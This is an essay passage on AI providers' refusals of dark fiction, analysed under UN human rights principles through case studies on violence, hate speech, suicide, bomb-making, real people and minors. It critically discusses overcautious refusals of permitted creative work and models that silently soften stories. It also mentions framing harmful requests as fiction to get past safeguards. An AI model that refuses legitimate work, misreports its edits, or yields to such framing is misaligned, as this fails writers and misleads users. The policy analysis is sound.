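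The UN human rights office's technology project, the UN B-Tech Project, turned to generative AI in November 2023. Its *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) announced three papers and argued that the Guiding Principles could add considerable value to responsible development of the technology. The joint declaration of October 2025 is the clearest official statement. In it, the OSCE media representative and the other experts called on companies that develop or deploy AI to comply with the principles, carry out due diligence at every stage with specific attention to freedom of expression, and publish the results.

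Aswad reaches the same conclusion for companies that offer general-purpose generative AI services. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt proposes criteria based on Article 19 for checking providers' rules about disinformation. Tech Policy Press' *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information* argues that companies including OpenAI and Google should have clear public rules and restrict content only in proportion to a real need. Irene Khan, Kaye's successor as special rapporteur, called for more corporate transparency in a June 2026 report, according to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*.

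None of this work was written for cases like the contented militia commander, and Kaye's proposals concern posts that users have already written. But the Guiding Principles apply to anything a company does that affects people's rights, so it is still reasonable to extend his proposals to refusals. The differences matter when a provider assesses how serious the effect is and what it can do about it.

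### One provider revises its fiction rule

Suppose a provider forbids its model to write violence from the point of view of a character who approves of it. The provider introduced the rule after a newspaper printed an unpleasant screenshot, and none of its staff asked how the rule would affect war novels. The provider now decides to follow the Guiding Principles.

The provider begins by working out whom the rule affects. This includes novelists, screenwriters, game designers and the retired bus driver with his horror stories. The man who had a stroke should be listed separately, because Principle 18 calls for special attention to people at heightened risk of marginalisation. The list must also include people who never use the product. Members of a real minority could suffer if someone used the system to produce propaganda against them, and a reader could be hurt by following instructions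 hidden in a story. The provider must also consider the rights of employees who review disturbing text.

Next, the provider should consult these people directly, in languages they can use. Consulting only famous novelists would not be enough, since they have editors and can write the scene themselves. The comedians in the Edinburgh study noticed that refusals fell more heavily on writers from minorities, so the provider should hear from such writers, as well as from disabled writers and survivors of atrocities. These groups may disagree with the novelists and with one another. Kaye recommended open calls for public comment, which would help, but writers who gave up on the system long ago are unlikely to see them.

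The provider then weighs the harm of refusing against the harm of complying. For each kind of request, its staff should write down what could happen, to whom, and how. "Someone might misuse it" isn't specific enough. They may find that the old rule covers several fears: that a story will contain usable instructions for an attack, that somebody will post it as propaganda, and that the company will be embarrassed again. The first two concern other people's rights. The third is a risk to the company, which the commentary to Principle 17 distinguishes from the risks to people that due diligence has to cover.

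Based on these findings, the company could replace the ban on approving narrators with narrower rules against the harms its staff identified. Rewriting the policy is easier than changing and testing the model, which has learned to refuse, and the filter, which still flags the word "massacre". Under Principle 19, someone should also have the authority and budget to act. The commentary to Principle 16 extends this concern to how a company rewards its staff, since a safety team paid bonuses only for the number of harmful texts it stops will also block many harmless ones.

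After the change, the company has to check whether it worked. Suppose 400 users each agree to share a fiction request that the system refused, and reviewers find that the new rules allow 120 of them. The model is then still applying the old rule to 30 percent of that sample. Staff also need to compare some completed stories with the requests behind them, to catch cases where the model softened the content without notice. And they should look for dangerous text that the new rules let through. If they find a lot, the old rule may have been preventing some harm, and they will have to revise the new one.

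Providers should publish much of what they learn. In his report on AI, Kaye asked companies to disclose how often users challenge removals and how often those challenges succeed. He had earlier suggested that companies build a kind of case law, a collection of real decisions with reasons. For fiction, a provider could publish fifty invented requests close to the limit of what it allows, say what its model should do with each, and explain why. A novelist would learn more from these examples than from an unexplained exception for artistic contexts.

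Principle 21 allows a company to withhold information that would put people at risk or reveal legitimate commercial secrets. A provider therefore need not explain how its filter detects instructions for making weapons, but it would be harder to justify secrecy about whether the filter blocks gay characters.

### Appeals and remedies

The novelist also needs a way to complain. Under Principle 29, companies should give people a direct way to raise concerns without first having to show that a human rights abuse has occurred. Under Principle 31, among other things, people should know the complaints process exists, it should have a clear procedure with a rough timetable, and the company should learn from the complaints. A thumbs-down button under a refusal falls well short of this standard, because the user can't tell whether anyone looks at the feedback.

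In the joint declaration, the OSCE representative and the other experts go further by asking companies to set a prompt and specific time limit for appeals against content decisions. They also want a human involved where a case depends on context or the company has imposed a severe measure. Judging a refused monologue plainly depends on context, but a large provider may refuse more requests in an hour than its staff could read in a year. A writer also gains little from an appeal decided days after she needed the scene.

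A workable arrangement would match the review process to what the user stands to lose. For an ordinary refusal, the system could name the rule it applied and let the user explain the scene, and a second model could then review the refusal. Human staff would handle closed accounts, deleted drafts and repeated refusals on the same book. Kaye was wary of automated complaint systems because they lack independent judgement, so staff should also regularly check a sample of the second model's decisions. Staff should read a user's draft only if she has asked for a review or agreed to share it, because reading it without her consent would expose the unpublished work the process is meant to protect.

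Under Principle 22, a company that finds it has caused harm should help put it right. For a wrongful refusal, this usually means writing the scene and correcting the rule that blocked it. A user who wrongly lost her account should get it back with her drafts, and perhaps a refund. A deleted manuscript cannot be recovered, which is a good reason to let users download their work before closing their account.

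Writers also need notice of changes. The joint declaration says technology providers should give newsrooms ample warning and reasonable alternatives when a change to an AI system could affect their editorial independence. It does not extend this to novelists, but a novelist halfway through writing a book with a particular model is in much the same position.

### How severity ranks the risks

No provider can fix everything at once, so under Principle 24, companies should start with the impacts that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to remedy. Severity depends on scale (how grave the impact is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability. In its guide to the principles, the United Nations gives severity more weight than probability, whereas ordinary business risk assessment considers both.

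Applied to dark fiction, these measures produce a ranking roughly like this:

| Possible impact | Scale | Scope | Can anyone put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist gets an open refusal of a horror scene | Usually slight | Many users | Mostly, since she can write it herself |
| The stroke survivor cannot finish his last four chapters | Serious for him | Few users | Only if he finds other help |
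| The provider deletes the only copy of a novel | Serious | Few users | No |
| A story gives a reader working instructions for a bomb | Death or injury | Possibly many people | No |

The provider should first stop the model from giving bomb instructions. If it has only one team to work on both problems, that team should fix the refusals of horror scenes afterwards.

Death is a more severe harm than a spoiled chapter, but it doesn't follow that a provider should refuse anything grim. Severity measures how bad an impact would be, and there must first be a plausible way for the company's product to bring that impact about. Instructions for a bomb can help somebody build one, but it is much harder to describe how a massacre scene without any usable information leads to a death. Principle 24 also concerns the order in which a company acts. Under the commentary, the company should eventually address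 all its adverse impacts, including the slight ones.

Any restriction a provider imposes must also reduce the risk it is meant to address. If the model leaves the bomb-making instructions out of a thriller, refusing to write the rest of the story protects nobody, even if the bomber is pleased with himself.

Scope also counts in the writers' favour, because one rule applies to all of a provider's users. If several large providers adopted the same rule, the combined effect on fiction might be considerable, though each provider would see only the effect on its own users.

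### May a children's or workplace product be narrower?

The bedtime-story app for five-year-olds can leave out massacres under these standards too. Kaye accepted that a company may consider the distinctive function of its service when judging whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate, and Aswad limits her argument about companies to general-purpose services. An accounting firm's assistant that helps only with accounts doesn't meaningfully restrict anyone's art, since employees who want to write horror stories can do so at home on another system.

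A narrow function doesn't excuse every restriction, though. If the bedtime app will write about a child with a mother and father but not about a child with two mothers, the age of its audience doesn't justify the difference. A company's responsibility to respect human rights covers the right not to be discriminated against, and the European Court of Human Rights has rejected the protection of children as a reason for hiding same-sex relationships from them.

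Teenagers are a harder case, because they have a right to freedom of expression and some of them write seriously. A provider can reasonably be more careful with a 14-year-old than with an adult, but it should consult young writers as well as parents and psychologists. If it estimates users' ages, it should also give adults whose writing is mistaken for a teenager's a quick way to correct the error, so that they aren't restricted to what is suitable for children.

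### Does the three-part test fit a company?

Kaye's critics generally share his wish to restrain the companies. They doubt that a test for states can do it.

Article 19(3) first requires a restriction to be "provided by law", and companies do not make law. When Kaye applied "legality" to them, he put the word in quotation marks and asked for clarity and predictability. A provider can meet that standard with a precise, public rule. But the condition also has a democratic side, because citizens can vote out a legislature and challenge its laws in court. The novelist has no vote on the provider's policy. Public consultation and an independent appeal only partly make up for this.

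Susan Benesch, who studies speech that leads to violence, examined the aims for which human rights law permits restrictions on speech. In *But Facebook's Not a Country* (2020), she pointed out that a government may restrict speech to protect national security, but a private company has no national security to protect. She still wanted companies to use human rights law, but argued that someone must first interpret each of its provisions for them. The same difficulty arises with public order and public morals. A state at least answers to the public whose morals it claims to defend, while a software company has no comparable standing to decide what is decent in another country.

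One answer is to let providers justify refusals mainly by the need to protect other people's rights, including their life, safety, privacy and reputation. This covers the strongest reasons for refusing to write something but excludes the wish to avoid bad publicity, which is often the actual reason. Some will think this too strict for a private business, which has freedoms of its own. A provider could respond by building a specialised product and saying so, but the exception for a service's function is open to abuse, since almost any company could describe its function in a way that justified its rules.

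Douek later argued in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021) that human rights law leaves so many questions open that companies can cite it for a wide range of decisions while borrowing its legitimacy. Barrie Sander's *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms* (2020) was more favourable to the human rights approach but also warned of this pitfall, among others. For example, a provider might announce that it refuses dark fiction "in line with international human rights standards" without saying which right it is protecting or from what.

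This danger is serious, and it comes mostly from letting a company judge its own compliance. The remedy is to insist on the parts of the test that outsiders can check. If a provider has to name the harm, explain how the text would cause it and publish its error rates, it can't easily use the language of rights to deflect criticism. Those disclosures give critics much more to use against the company than a promise to be responsible would.

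Scale is another problem, because an AI system must answer in seconds, while a court can spend months on one painting, as the Korean courts did. A provider cannot run a full proportionality analysis on every request for a ghost story, but it can apply the test to its rules and to the mistakes they produce. In a separate 2021 article, *Governing Online Speech*, Douek argued that platforms working at this scale cannot avoid errors and should choose openly which kinds of error to prefer. Wrongly refusing might be the worse error when a user asks for a murder scene, but wrongly complying is plainly worse when the request is for a nerve gas recipe.

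A provider can therefore use the test to give reasons for its rules that others can dispute. The test cannot give the provider a legislature's authority, and passing it shows only that one of the provider's rules is defensible.

### The test in private hands

The Oversight Board is the most developed attempt to apply Article 19 inside a company. It is a panel of outside experts that reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta set up the board and funds it through a trust. The company must follow the board's rulings on particular posts but not its broader recommendations.

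In January 2022, an Instagram account that promotes British music posted a clip of "Secrets Not Safe", a drill track by the rapper Chinx (OS). Drill is a kind of rap in which performers often boast about violence and taunt their rivals. London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review every post containing the track, warning that it could provoke retaliation. Meta decided that a reference to a shooting was a veiled threat and removed the clip.

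The board overturned that decision in November 2022. It accepted that Meta could legitimately act to protect people's safety, but found too little evidence that the lyrics contained a credible threat. Without such evidence, it thought Meta should have given more weight to the artistic nature of the track. The board also learned, through a freedom of information request, that the police had made 286 requests about music to social media and streaming companies over twelve months. All of them concerned drill, and 255 led to removals.

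Those figures matter more than what happened to one clip. Each removal might have looked prudent to the employee who approved it, but together they show that a police force and several companies treated a genre created largely by young Black musicians as evidence of danger. A provider that tracked its refusals by genre and subject could find a similar pattern in its own system.

An earlier case involved the sort of mistake filters make with fiction. In August 2021, an Indigenous artist in North America posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional beaded work, about the abuse of Indigenous children in residential schools. Its title, "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", quoted a slogan used by the people who had run such schools. An automated system flagged the post, one reviewer removed it as hate speech, and another rejected the artist's appeal. Meta restored it only after the board took up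 the case, and called the removal an error. The board agreed, finding that the post plainly criticized the hatred it quoted.

Both works already existed, so the board could examine them and consider who had made or shared them. A provider that refuses to write a scene has less to examine, so its reasons are harder to test and it has more reason to ask the writer for context. The board also hears only a tiny fraction of the complaints from Meta's users. The board's work shows that a private body can apply the three-part test sensibly to a few cases when it has months to consider them and a budget for the work.

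### Where binding law begins

In the European Union, part of Kaye's proposal has become law. Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act requires intermediary services to apply their restrictions in a diligent, objective and proportionate way, with due regard to users' fundamental rights under the EU's Charter. The Charter includes freedom of expression, and its Article 13 provides that the arts shall be free of constraint. If Article 14(4) covers the novelist's provider, she can cite a legal obligation as well as a voluntary standard.

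It is doubtful that Article 14 applies to a chatbot's refusal. The Act defines intermediary services as those that carry, temporarily copy or store information that their users provide, and Article 14 concerns restrictions on that information, whereas a chatbot produces new text. The novelist could argue that her prompt is information she provided and that the refusal restricts what she can do with it, but the provider would answer that it never offered merely to store or pass on her prompt. The Act does not mention chatbots, and the question is unsettled.

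The Act may apply more easily to some parts of an AI product, such as search. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far more than the 45 million at which the Act's strictest duties can begin. The European Commission said it was assessing whether to treat the service as a very large search engine. Rules for search would more clearly help someone looking for accounts of a real massacre than someone asking ChatGPT to write about a fictional one.

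The novelist's best argument may concern the manuscript she brought with her. If she keeps it in the provider's system, the provider is storing information at her request, much as an online document service does. If the provider deleted the manuscript or locked her out because of what a chapter contains, she could argue that it was acting as a hosting service and had to respect her rights under Article 14(4). The Act would then give a chapter she had written more protection than one she was asking the system to write.

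## Which refusals of dark fiction can be justified?

A provider of a general-purpose AI system that wants to test its refusals in the spirit of Article 19 can put four questions to each of them:

1. Has the provider published a rule that covers the text, and can a writer predict from it what the system will decline?
2. What harm would the text do, and to whom?
3. Would refusing this particular text prevent that harm?
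4. Would something milder prevent it too?

The provider has to justify a refusal because it is withholding something it offers to other writers, and the refusal is unjustified if any part of that justification fails. A clear rule is the easiest part to provide, but it does the least to justify the refusal. A provider could announce that its model will never write about death, and every writer would know what to expect, but the rule would still be silly.

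### How a request differs from a book

Bookshops sell fiction far nastier than much of what AI systems refuse to write. A provider can reply that selling printed novels is different from writing stories on request. An editor has usually read a printed novel before any customer does, and reviewers can criticize it because they all have the same text. An AI system writes a story for one person, whose age and purpose it does not know, and perhaps nobody else ever reads it.

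This privacy mostly favours the user, since a story with one reader cannot incite a crowd. But it also means that nobody is close enough to notice when something is wrong. A man can ask every night for a more detailed story about hurting his former wife, whereas an editor would have spoken to him about it early on.

An AI system's ability to write on demand matters most when a story contains dangerous information that would work in real life. A user can ask the system whether a villain's method would succeed with different materials, which the reader of a printed thriller cannot ask its author. Scale matters for propaganda and harassment, because two hundred versions do more damage than one. Neither writing on demand nor scale makes a scene that is only horrible much more harmful than it would be in print.

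Uncertainty about a user's age and purpose is less specific to AI than it seems. A bookseller does not know why a customer wants a novel about a poisoner, and librarians lend horror to 15-year-olds. People sometimes present a request for harmful material as fiction to get past a model's safeguards, and researchers have repeatedly shown that this can work. So a provider cannot accept a request just because it is labelled as a story. But this trick is only worth trying when the text would be useful outside the story, as with a recipe for a poison rather than a description of a frightened prisoner.

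Providers also act unusually early. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) collects accounts from eleven organisations that handle synthetic media, meaning pictures, video and sound made or altered with AI. One of them, the video company Synthesia, checks material when a customer creates it rather than leaving this to the platforms that later distribute it. It sorts requests into those that are obviously harmful, obviously harmless or unclear.

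Leibowicz and Cardona favour such early checks because they reduce what platforms have to catch. They also want companies to record and disclose how they decide grey-zone cases, and doubt that voluntary commitments alone will make companies do this. Early checks make more sense for video than for novels, because a chapter in a war novel doesn't deceive anyone the way a convincing fake video of a politician can as soon as somebody posts it.

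### Torture, and a massacre told by the killer

Suppose a writer asks for a scene in which soldiers torture a captured courier. The scene may upset its reader, but at this point the only reader is the writer who asked for it. Schools assign Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* even though its climax takes place in a torture chamber. Refusing to write the scene would not protect any real person from torture.

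A provider might reasonably keep the injuries less explicit by default, if it tells users and lets adults change the setting. It could also leave out practical detail that would help a real interrogator, since hardly any novel needs it. It can take both precautions without refusing to write the scene.

The massacre narrated by the contented commander adds only his approval, so any case for refusing it has to rest on that. Jonathan Littell's *The Kindly Ones*, which won the Prix Goncourt in 2006, has a similar narrator, an unrepentant SS officer. A provider could plausibly fear imitation, because some real attackers have left manifestos and found admirers. But those admirers want a real killer and a real cause, which a story about an invented commander in an invented village doesn't give them.

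The answer could change if a user wanted a heroic first-person story narrated by a real gunman who had killed people the month before. Survivors and the gunman's admirers could come across it. The system might suggest inventing the gunman and the town, and decline if the user insisted on a tribute. But it should not refuse all fiction about real perpetrators, since a historical novel about Rwanda or Srebrenica may well need them.

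The novelist's own scene poses no danger, so preventing harm does not justify refusing to write it. Nor does it justify softening the scene without telling the novelist, for example by making the commander remorseful as a compromise.

### A racist speech, in a chapter and alone

A user is writing a novel set in 1964. In the ninth chapter, a town councillor tells a packed hall why an immigrant family must not be allowed to buy the house on Mill Lane. The user has already described the hall, the councillor's mortified daughter and the family listening from the back row. The speech has to be persuasive because the audience is going to vote for him.

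Readers from the family's community may find the speech painful, but a note at the front of the book would warn them. Refusing to write the speech would leave a novel about racism without persuasive racists, a poor result for the people the rule is supposed to protect, some of whom are writing such novels.

Suppose the user asks only for the speech, six hundred words against a real minority, without the councillor or Mill Lane. The wording could be nearly the same, but the system would no longer have those details as evidence of what the text is for, and the user could post the speech as is.

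If a system will write a character's speech as part of a chapter but not on its own, the refusal stops only people who don't bother to invent a chapter. Anyone else can cut the speech out in seconds. The system would do better to ask who is speaking, who is listening and what happens next. OpenAI tells its models not to question users about their intent when deciding whether to refuse, but these questions are about the scene. Any co-writer would ask them, and a novelist can answer them in a sentence.

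A propagandist can lie about writing fiction, but the speech he gets will be full of story details, such as Mill Lane, hecklers and a daughter walking out, and he will have to rewrite it before he can use it. This protection is modest, but it hardly burdens honest writers.

A refusal is justified when the user will not supply any setting, or when the request itself suggests that the text will be distributed. Someone who wants the speech in five versions for five named towns, each with a slogan, is planning a campaign. The harm then falls on identifiable people, and the provider is declining to do a large part of the campaign's work. The provider would still need a published rule that covers these cases specifically, because the Mill Lane novelist cannot tell from a rule against "hateful content" that she may carry on.

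### A suicidal narrator

Suppose a user asks for a monologue by a woman who has decided to die. This is the only case here in which the user may be the person at risk, because she could be describing herself rather than a character.

The city of Leipzig banned Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1775 for fear that readers would copy its hero's suicide, and researchers now use the name "Werther effect" for a rise in suicides after prominent accounts of one. The World Health Organization advises journalists to leave out the method and say where people can find help, but it does not ask them to avoid the subject.

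The same approach suits fiction. The system can write the narrator's despair, her bad jokes and her reasons without describing a method. Leaving out the method protects a user in danger, and the novelist loses little because such a monologue is rarely about the method.

The system can also ask, in a line beside the draft, whether this is for a story and how the user is doing. It should need much less evidence to ask than to refuse. An unnecessary question takes a novelist a few seconds to answer and may annoy her, particularly if she has survived a suicide attempt and is tired of people treating her as fragile, but mistaking a suicidal person for a novelist could be fatal.

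The system should stop drafting if, for example, the user says the narrator is herself, or asks for a farewell letter to people who are plainly her real family. A bare refusal would also be a bad answer, because it would shut out a person who has just said something terrible. Declining is defensible only if the system keeps talking to her and directs her towards people who can help.

Someone writing a long novel may have to tell the system every evening for a year that her work is fiction. A provider could let her mark the project as fiction once. The system would then stop asking about the character but still respond if she began to write about herself.

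### A thriller that asks for working instructions

A thriller writer needs a scene in which a man builds a bomb at his kitchen table. The writer wants it to be accurate, and asks for the materials and steps.

Working instructions in a novel could kill people who have nothing to do with the book. They work equally well whether a character or a manual gives them, unlike the earlier scenes, which had no use beyond being read. The provider can state the rule in one sentence, and a content note or age check would not stop the instructions from working.

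However, the rule covers the instructions, not the scene. The scene is frightening because of the man's steady hands, the neighbour who knocks to borrow a ladder, and the child's drawing on the fridge. Few readers could tell whether the chemistry was right. The system can write these details and leave the method vague, so refusing the whole chapter fails on the fourth question.

The AI tool should tell the writer what it left out. Planting false details without saying so would deceive an author who cares about accuracy, and he might defend those details to his editor.

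Some published thrillers have taught readers criminal methods that work. Frederick Forsyth's *The Day of the Jackal* (1971) described a real way of getting a false British passport, and the fraud is still named after the novel. The sensible remedy was to improve the checks on passport applications, not to withdraw the book. A provider could take the same relaxed view of minor crimes, such as burglary through a window, especially where the method is common knowledge. The case for an absolute rule against describing a method is stronger the more people could die and the more the text would add to what a reader could easily find.

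The writer has his own legal reason to accept the omission. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Research for a novel might count as a reasonable excuse, but he would rather not have to argue that in court.

### A violent or sexual story about a real person

*The Day of the Jackal* is about a plot to kill Charles de Gaulle, a real president who had died the year before the novel came out. Respectable fiction already includes violence against real, named people, and a rule against all such violence would remove a good deal of satire and most political thrillers.

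The harm is different when the story names a classmate, a colleague or a former wife. Article 17 of the ICCPR protects that person's privacy, honour and reputation. A sexual story about a real woman can humiliate her even if every reader knows it is invented. A violent one can frighten her, particularly if it names the street where she lives.

Recent laws deal mainly with pictures. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including fakes, without their consent, but it does not cover prose. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years in prison for crimes that involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. Because the case also involved real images and threats, we can infer little from it about the punishment for fake images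 alone.

Written stories fall under older laws on threats, harassment, defamation and privacy, which leave gaps. In 1995 American prosecutors charged Jake Baker, a University of Michigan student who had posted a story about torturing and killing a woman and given her a classmate's real name. By the time a judge ruled, the charges rested on emails in which Baker and another man discussed similar fantasies. Two courts held that the emails were not threats. The classmate's fear was still real, and a provider may consider such fear even when a prosecution would fail.

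Germany's Federal Constitutional Court offers a more useful standard. In 2007 it upheld a ban on Maxim Biller's novel *Esra*, because people could recognise his former girlfriend in the heroine and the book described her sex life. The court reasoned that the more a novel touches the most private parts of a real person's life, the more the author must fictionalise that person. Under this standard, a novelist can portray a president's public conduct with hardly any disguise, but nobody should be able to identify a private person whose sex life is described, which takes more than changing one letter of her name.

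A user may object that he will never show the story to anyone. Keeping it private would make the harm less likely, but the system can't verify that he will, and he could easily send the text to the woman it depicts or to her whole school. He could also invent a character instead. If he insists on using the real woman, it is hard to see what the novel would lose by the refusal.

A flat rule against writing about sexual violence by real, named people would badly hurt survivors who want to write about their own experience. If a woman is writing a memoir about a man who raped her, the system should help her tell what happened. It could use a false name in the draft and explain that she risks a defamation suit if she publishes his real name. She can then decide whether to restore it.

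### Sexual content involving a minor

The law on sexual exploitation of children is the strictest in this field, though it is less uniform on prose than many people assume. The main treaty is the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (2000), on the sale and sexual exploitation of children. It has 178 parties, according to *Online sexual exploitation of children*. They include the United States and China, which have no human rights Covenant in common.

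The protocol requires states to criminalise producing, distributing and selling "child pornography", a term now discouraged by the committee that monitors the protocol. The definition covers any representation, "by whatever means", of a child in real or simulated explicit sexual activities. States must also make companies liable where appropriate, so a provider has to consider its own liability as well as the user's.

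"By whatever means" is broad enough to include prose, but the committee has not said that it does. Anime News Network (2019) noticed that a draft of the committee's guidelines listed written materials in print or online among the examples, and that the final version left the list out. The final version (United Nations, 2019) "encourages" states to cover material depicting children who do not exist, particularly when somebody uses it in the course of exploiting real children, which suggests that the committee did not think the protocol already required this. The newer UN convention on cybercrime also leaves the choice to states. Its definition covers visual material and "may include written or audio content", as quoted in a hostile commentary, *UN Cybercrime Treaty Opens the Door to Child Pornography and Pedophilia* (Gennarini, 2025).

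National laws differ. In New South Wales, Lauren Mastrosa published *Daddy's Little Toy* under a pen name in March 2025, as an online pre-release that 21 people read. Its main character is an 18-year-old who role-plays as a toddler with an older man. Police arrested Mastrosa after a complaint, and in February 2026 Judge Bree Chisholm found her guilty of producing, possessing and distributing child abuse material. The judge held that, despite the character's stated age, the book left readers with the image of a man and a young child.

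In April the judge gave Mastrosa an 18-month community corrections order instead of a prison term and placed her on the Child Protection Register for eight years. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison. The defence had argued that the characters were fictional and that Mastrosa had set out to write an erotic book and made a mistake (Bolza, *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book*). She appealed against her conviction and sentence, and the appeal was due before Parramatta District Court in June 2026 (Bolza, *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book*), so a higher court may have changed the result.

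Canada's law also covers written material, but its courts have narrowed it. In 2001 the Supreme Court made an exception for work that a person creates alone and keeps strictly for private use. That exception might not cover text that an AI system wrote and a provider stores. In 2020 a Quebec judge acquitted the horror novelist Yvan Godbout, whom prosecutors had charged over a scene of abuse in his retelling of *Hansel and Gretel*. The judge also held that parts of the legal definition were too broad.

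American law has moved furthest from the Australian position. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on fictional images in 2002. In 2026 a federal appeals court relied on that ruling to uphold the dismissal of a charge against Steven Anderegg for privately possessing AI-generated images, although he still faces charges for making and sharing them (IJR's *Appeals Court Rules AI Child Porn Legal in Homes*). The case concerned pictures, but words alone can still be criminal in the United States if they are legally obscene.

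These laws are severe, but it is hard to establish whether such fiction causes harm. Unlike a photograph of abuse, an invented story does not record a crime against a child. The prosecutor in Sydney said that Mastrosa's novel normalised abuse and fuelled the market for it, but that is a claim about what readers will do, which is difficult to test.

A provider can nevertheless justify refusing all sexual depiction of minors, including in fiction, and has a stronger case than a censor of printed books. Abusers can use such material on real children, the danger the committee singles out. An AI system could also produce unlimited amounts of it on request, and cannot determine whether an invented name stands for a real child. Checking the user's age would not help, because the user's age is not the problem. The rule is also easy to state, the possible victims cannot protect themselves, and the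 text would be a crime in some of the countries where users live.

A rule against sexual descriptions of children cannot justify refusing to help with fiction about child abuse. A novel on the subject may need the girl who finally tells a teacher, the mother who preferred not to know, and the trial at which a barrister calls the girl a liar. None of this requires a sexual description, and an AI system should help to write it well. The rule will still exclude some lawful books, perhaps including Godbout's. That is a real loss to literature, but a small one, because the author can write around a single passage.

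A system that openly refuses to write such a scene and names the rule may also help the writer by warning them. Mastrosa got no such warning, and the judge found that she seemed shocked by her arrest.

### Classifying instead of refusing

Film boards had to deal with works unsuitable for some audiences long before AI providers did. The classification scheme that Shaheed preferred to censorship leaves works in the highest category uncut, except for material that a court has prohibited.

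The equivalent for an AI system is an adult setting in which the model writes any scene that does not cause one of the serious harms above. The comparison is imperfect because a film board can watch a finished film before classifying it, whereas an AI provider has to classify kinds of scene before the story is written. Users could choose how explicit the violence and sex should be when they start a book, and change those settings later.

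The people who classify works should also be disinterested, but a provider has sales and a reputation to protect. Shaheed noted that private voluntary associations already rate works in some countries. Providers could ask such an association, with novelists among its members, to write the categories. Shaheed also warned that classification can become a tool of oppression and that some states keep a top rating that amounts to a ban. If a company keeps promising an adult setting but never launches it, the effect is much the same as a ban.

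An adult setting is a mild measure, but it can put users' privacy at risk because the provider has to determine who is an adult. A provider can ask for an identity document, scan the user's face, or estimate the user's age from how they write. The first two methods can link a name or a face to violent and sexual drafts, and the third requires analysing the drafts themselves. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had used to review appeals about age.

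For some writers, a leak that linked them to their work would be worse than a refusal. Shaheed reported that several countries criminalise references to homosexual relationships in literature. If a man in one of them had to upload his passport before using an AI tool to write a gay love story, a leak could expose him to prosecution.

A provider can reduce the privacy risk by having a separate company confirm only that the user is over 18, without passing on her name or learning what she writes, and by ensuring that the proof of age is deleted afterwards. It can also ask for proof less often. Age is a good reason for caution with explicit sex and extreme gore, but there is little reason to demand a passport for a massacre scene when a 15-year-old could borrow a book with a similar scene from a library.

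Content notes are much less restrictive. They do little for a user who has just asked for the scene, but are more useful to the friends and customers who read it later. The voice-cloning company Respeecher, one of the eleven organisations that Leibowicz and Cardona studied, reported that creators worried labels could break an audience's immersion. A note before the chapter is less likely to do this than a warning in the middle.

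The simplest measure is to disclose what the system has left out. It could add a note under the bomb-maker's scene that the method is deliberately vague, and one under the memoir that the name is a placeholder. Writers would not have to show identification or explain their motives. They could then fill the gap, leave it, or complain about it, without having to reread the chapter for other omissions.
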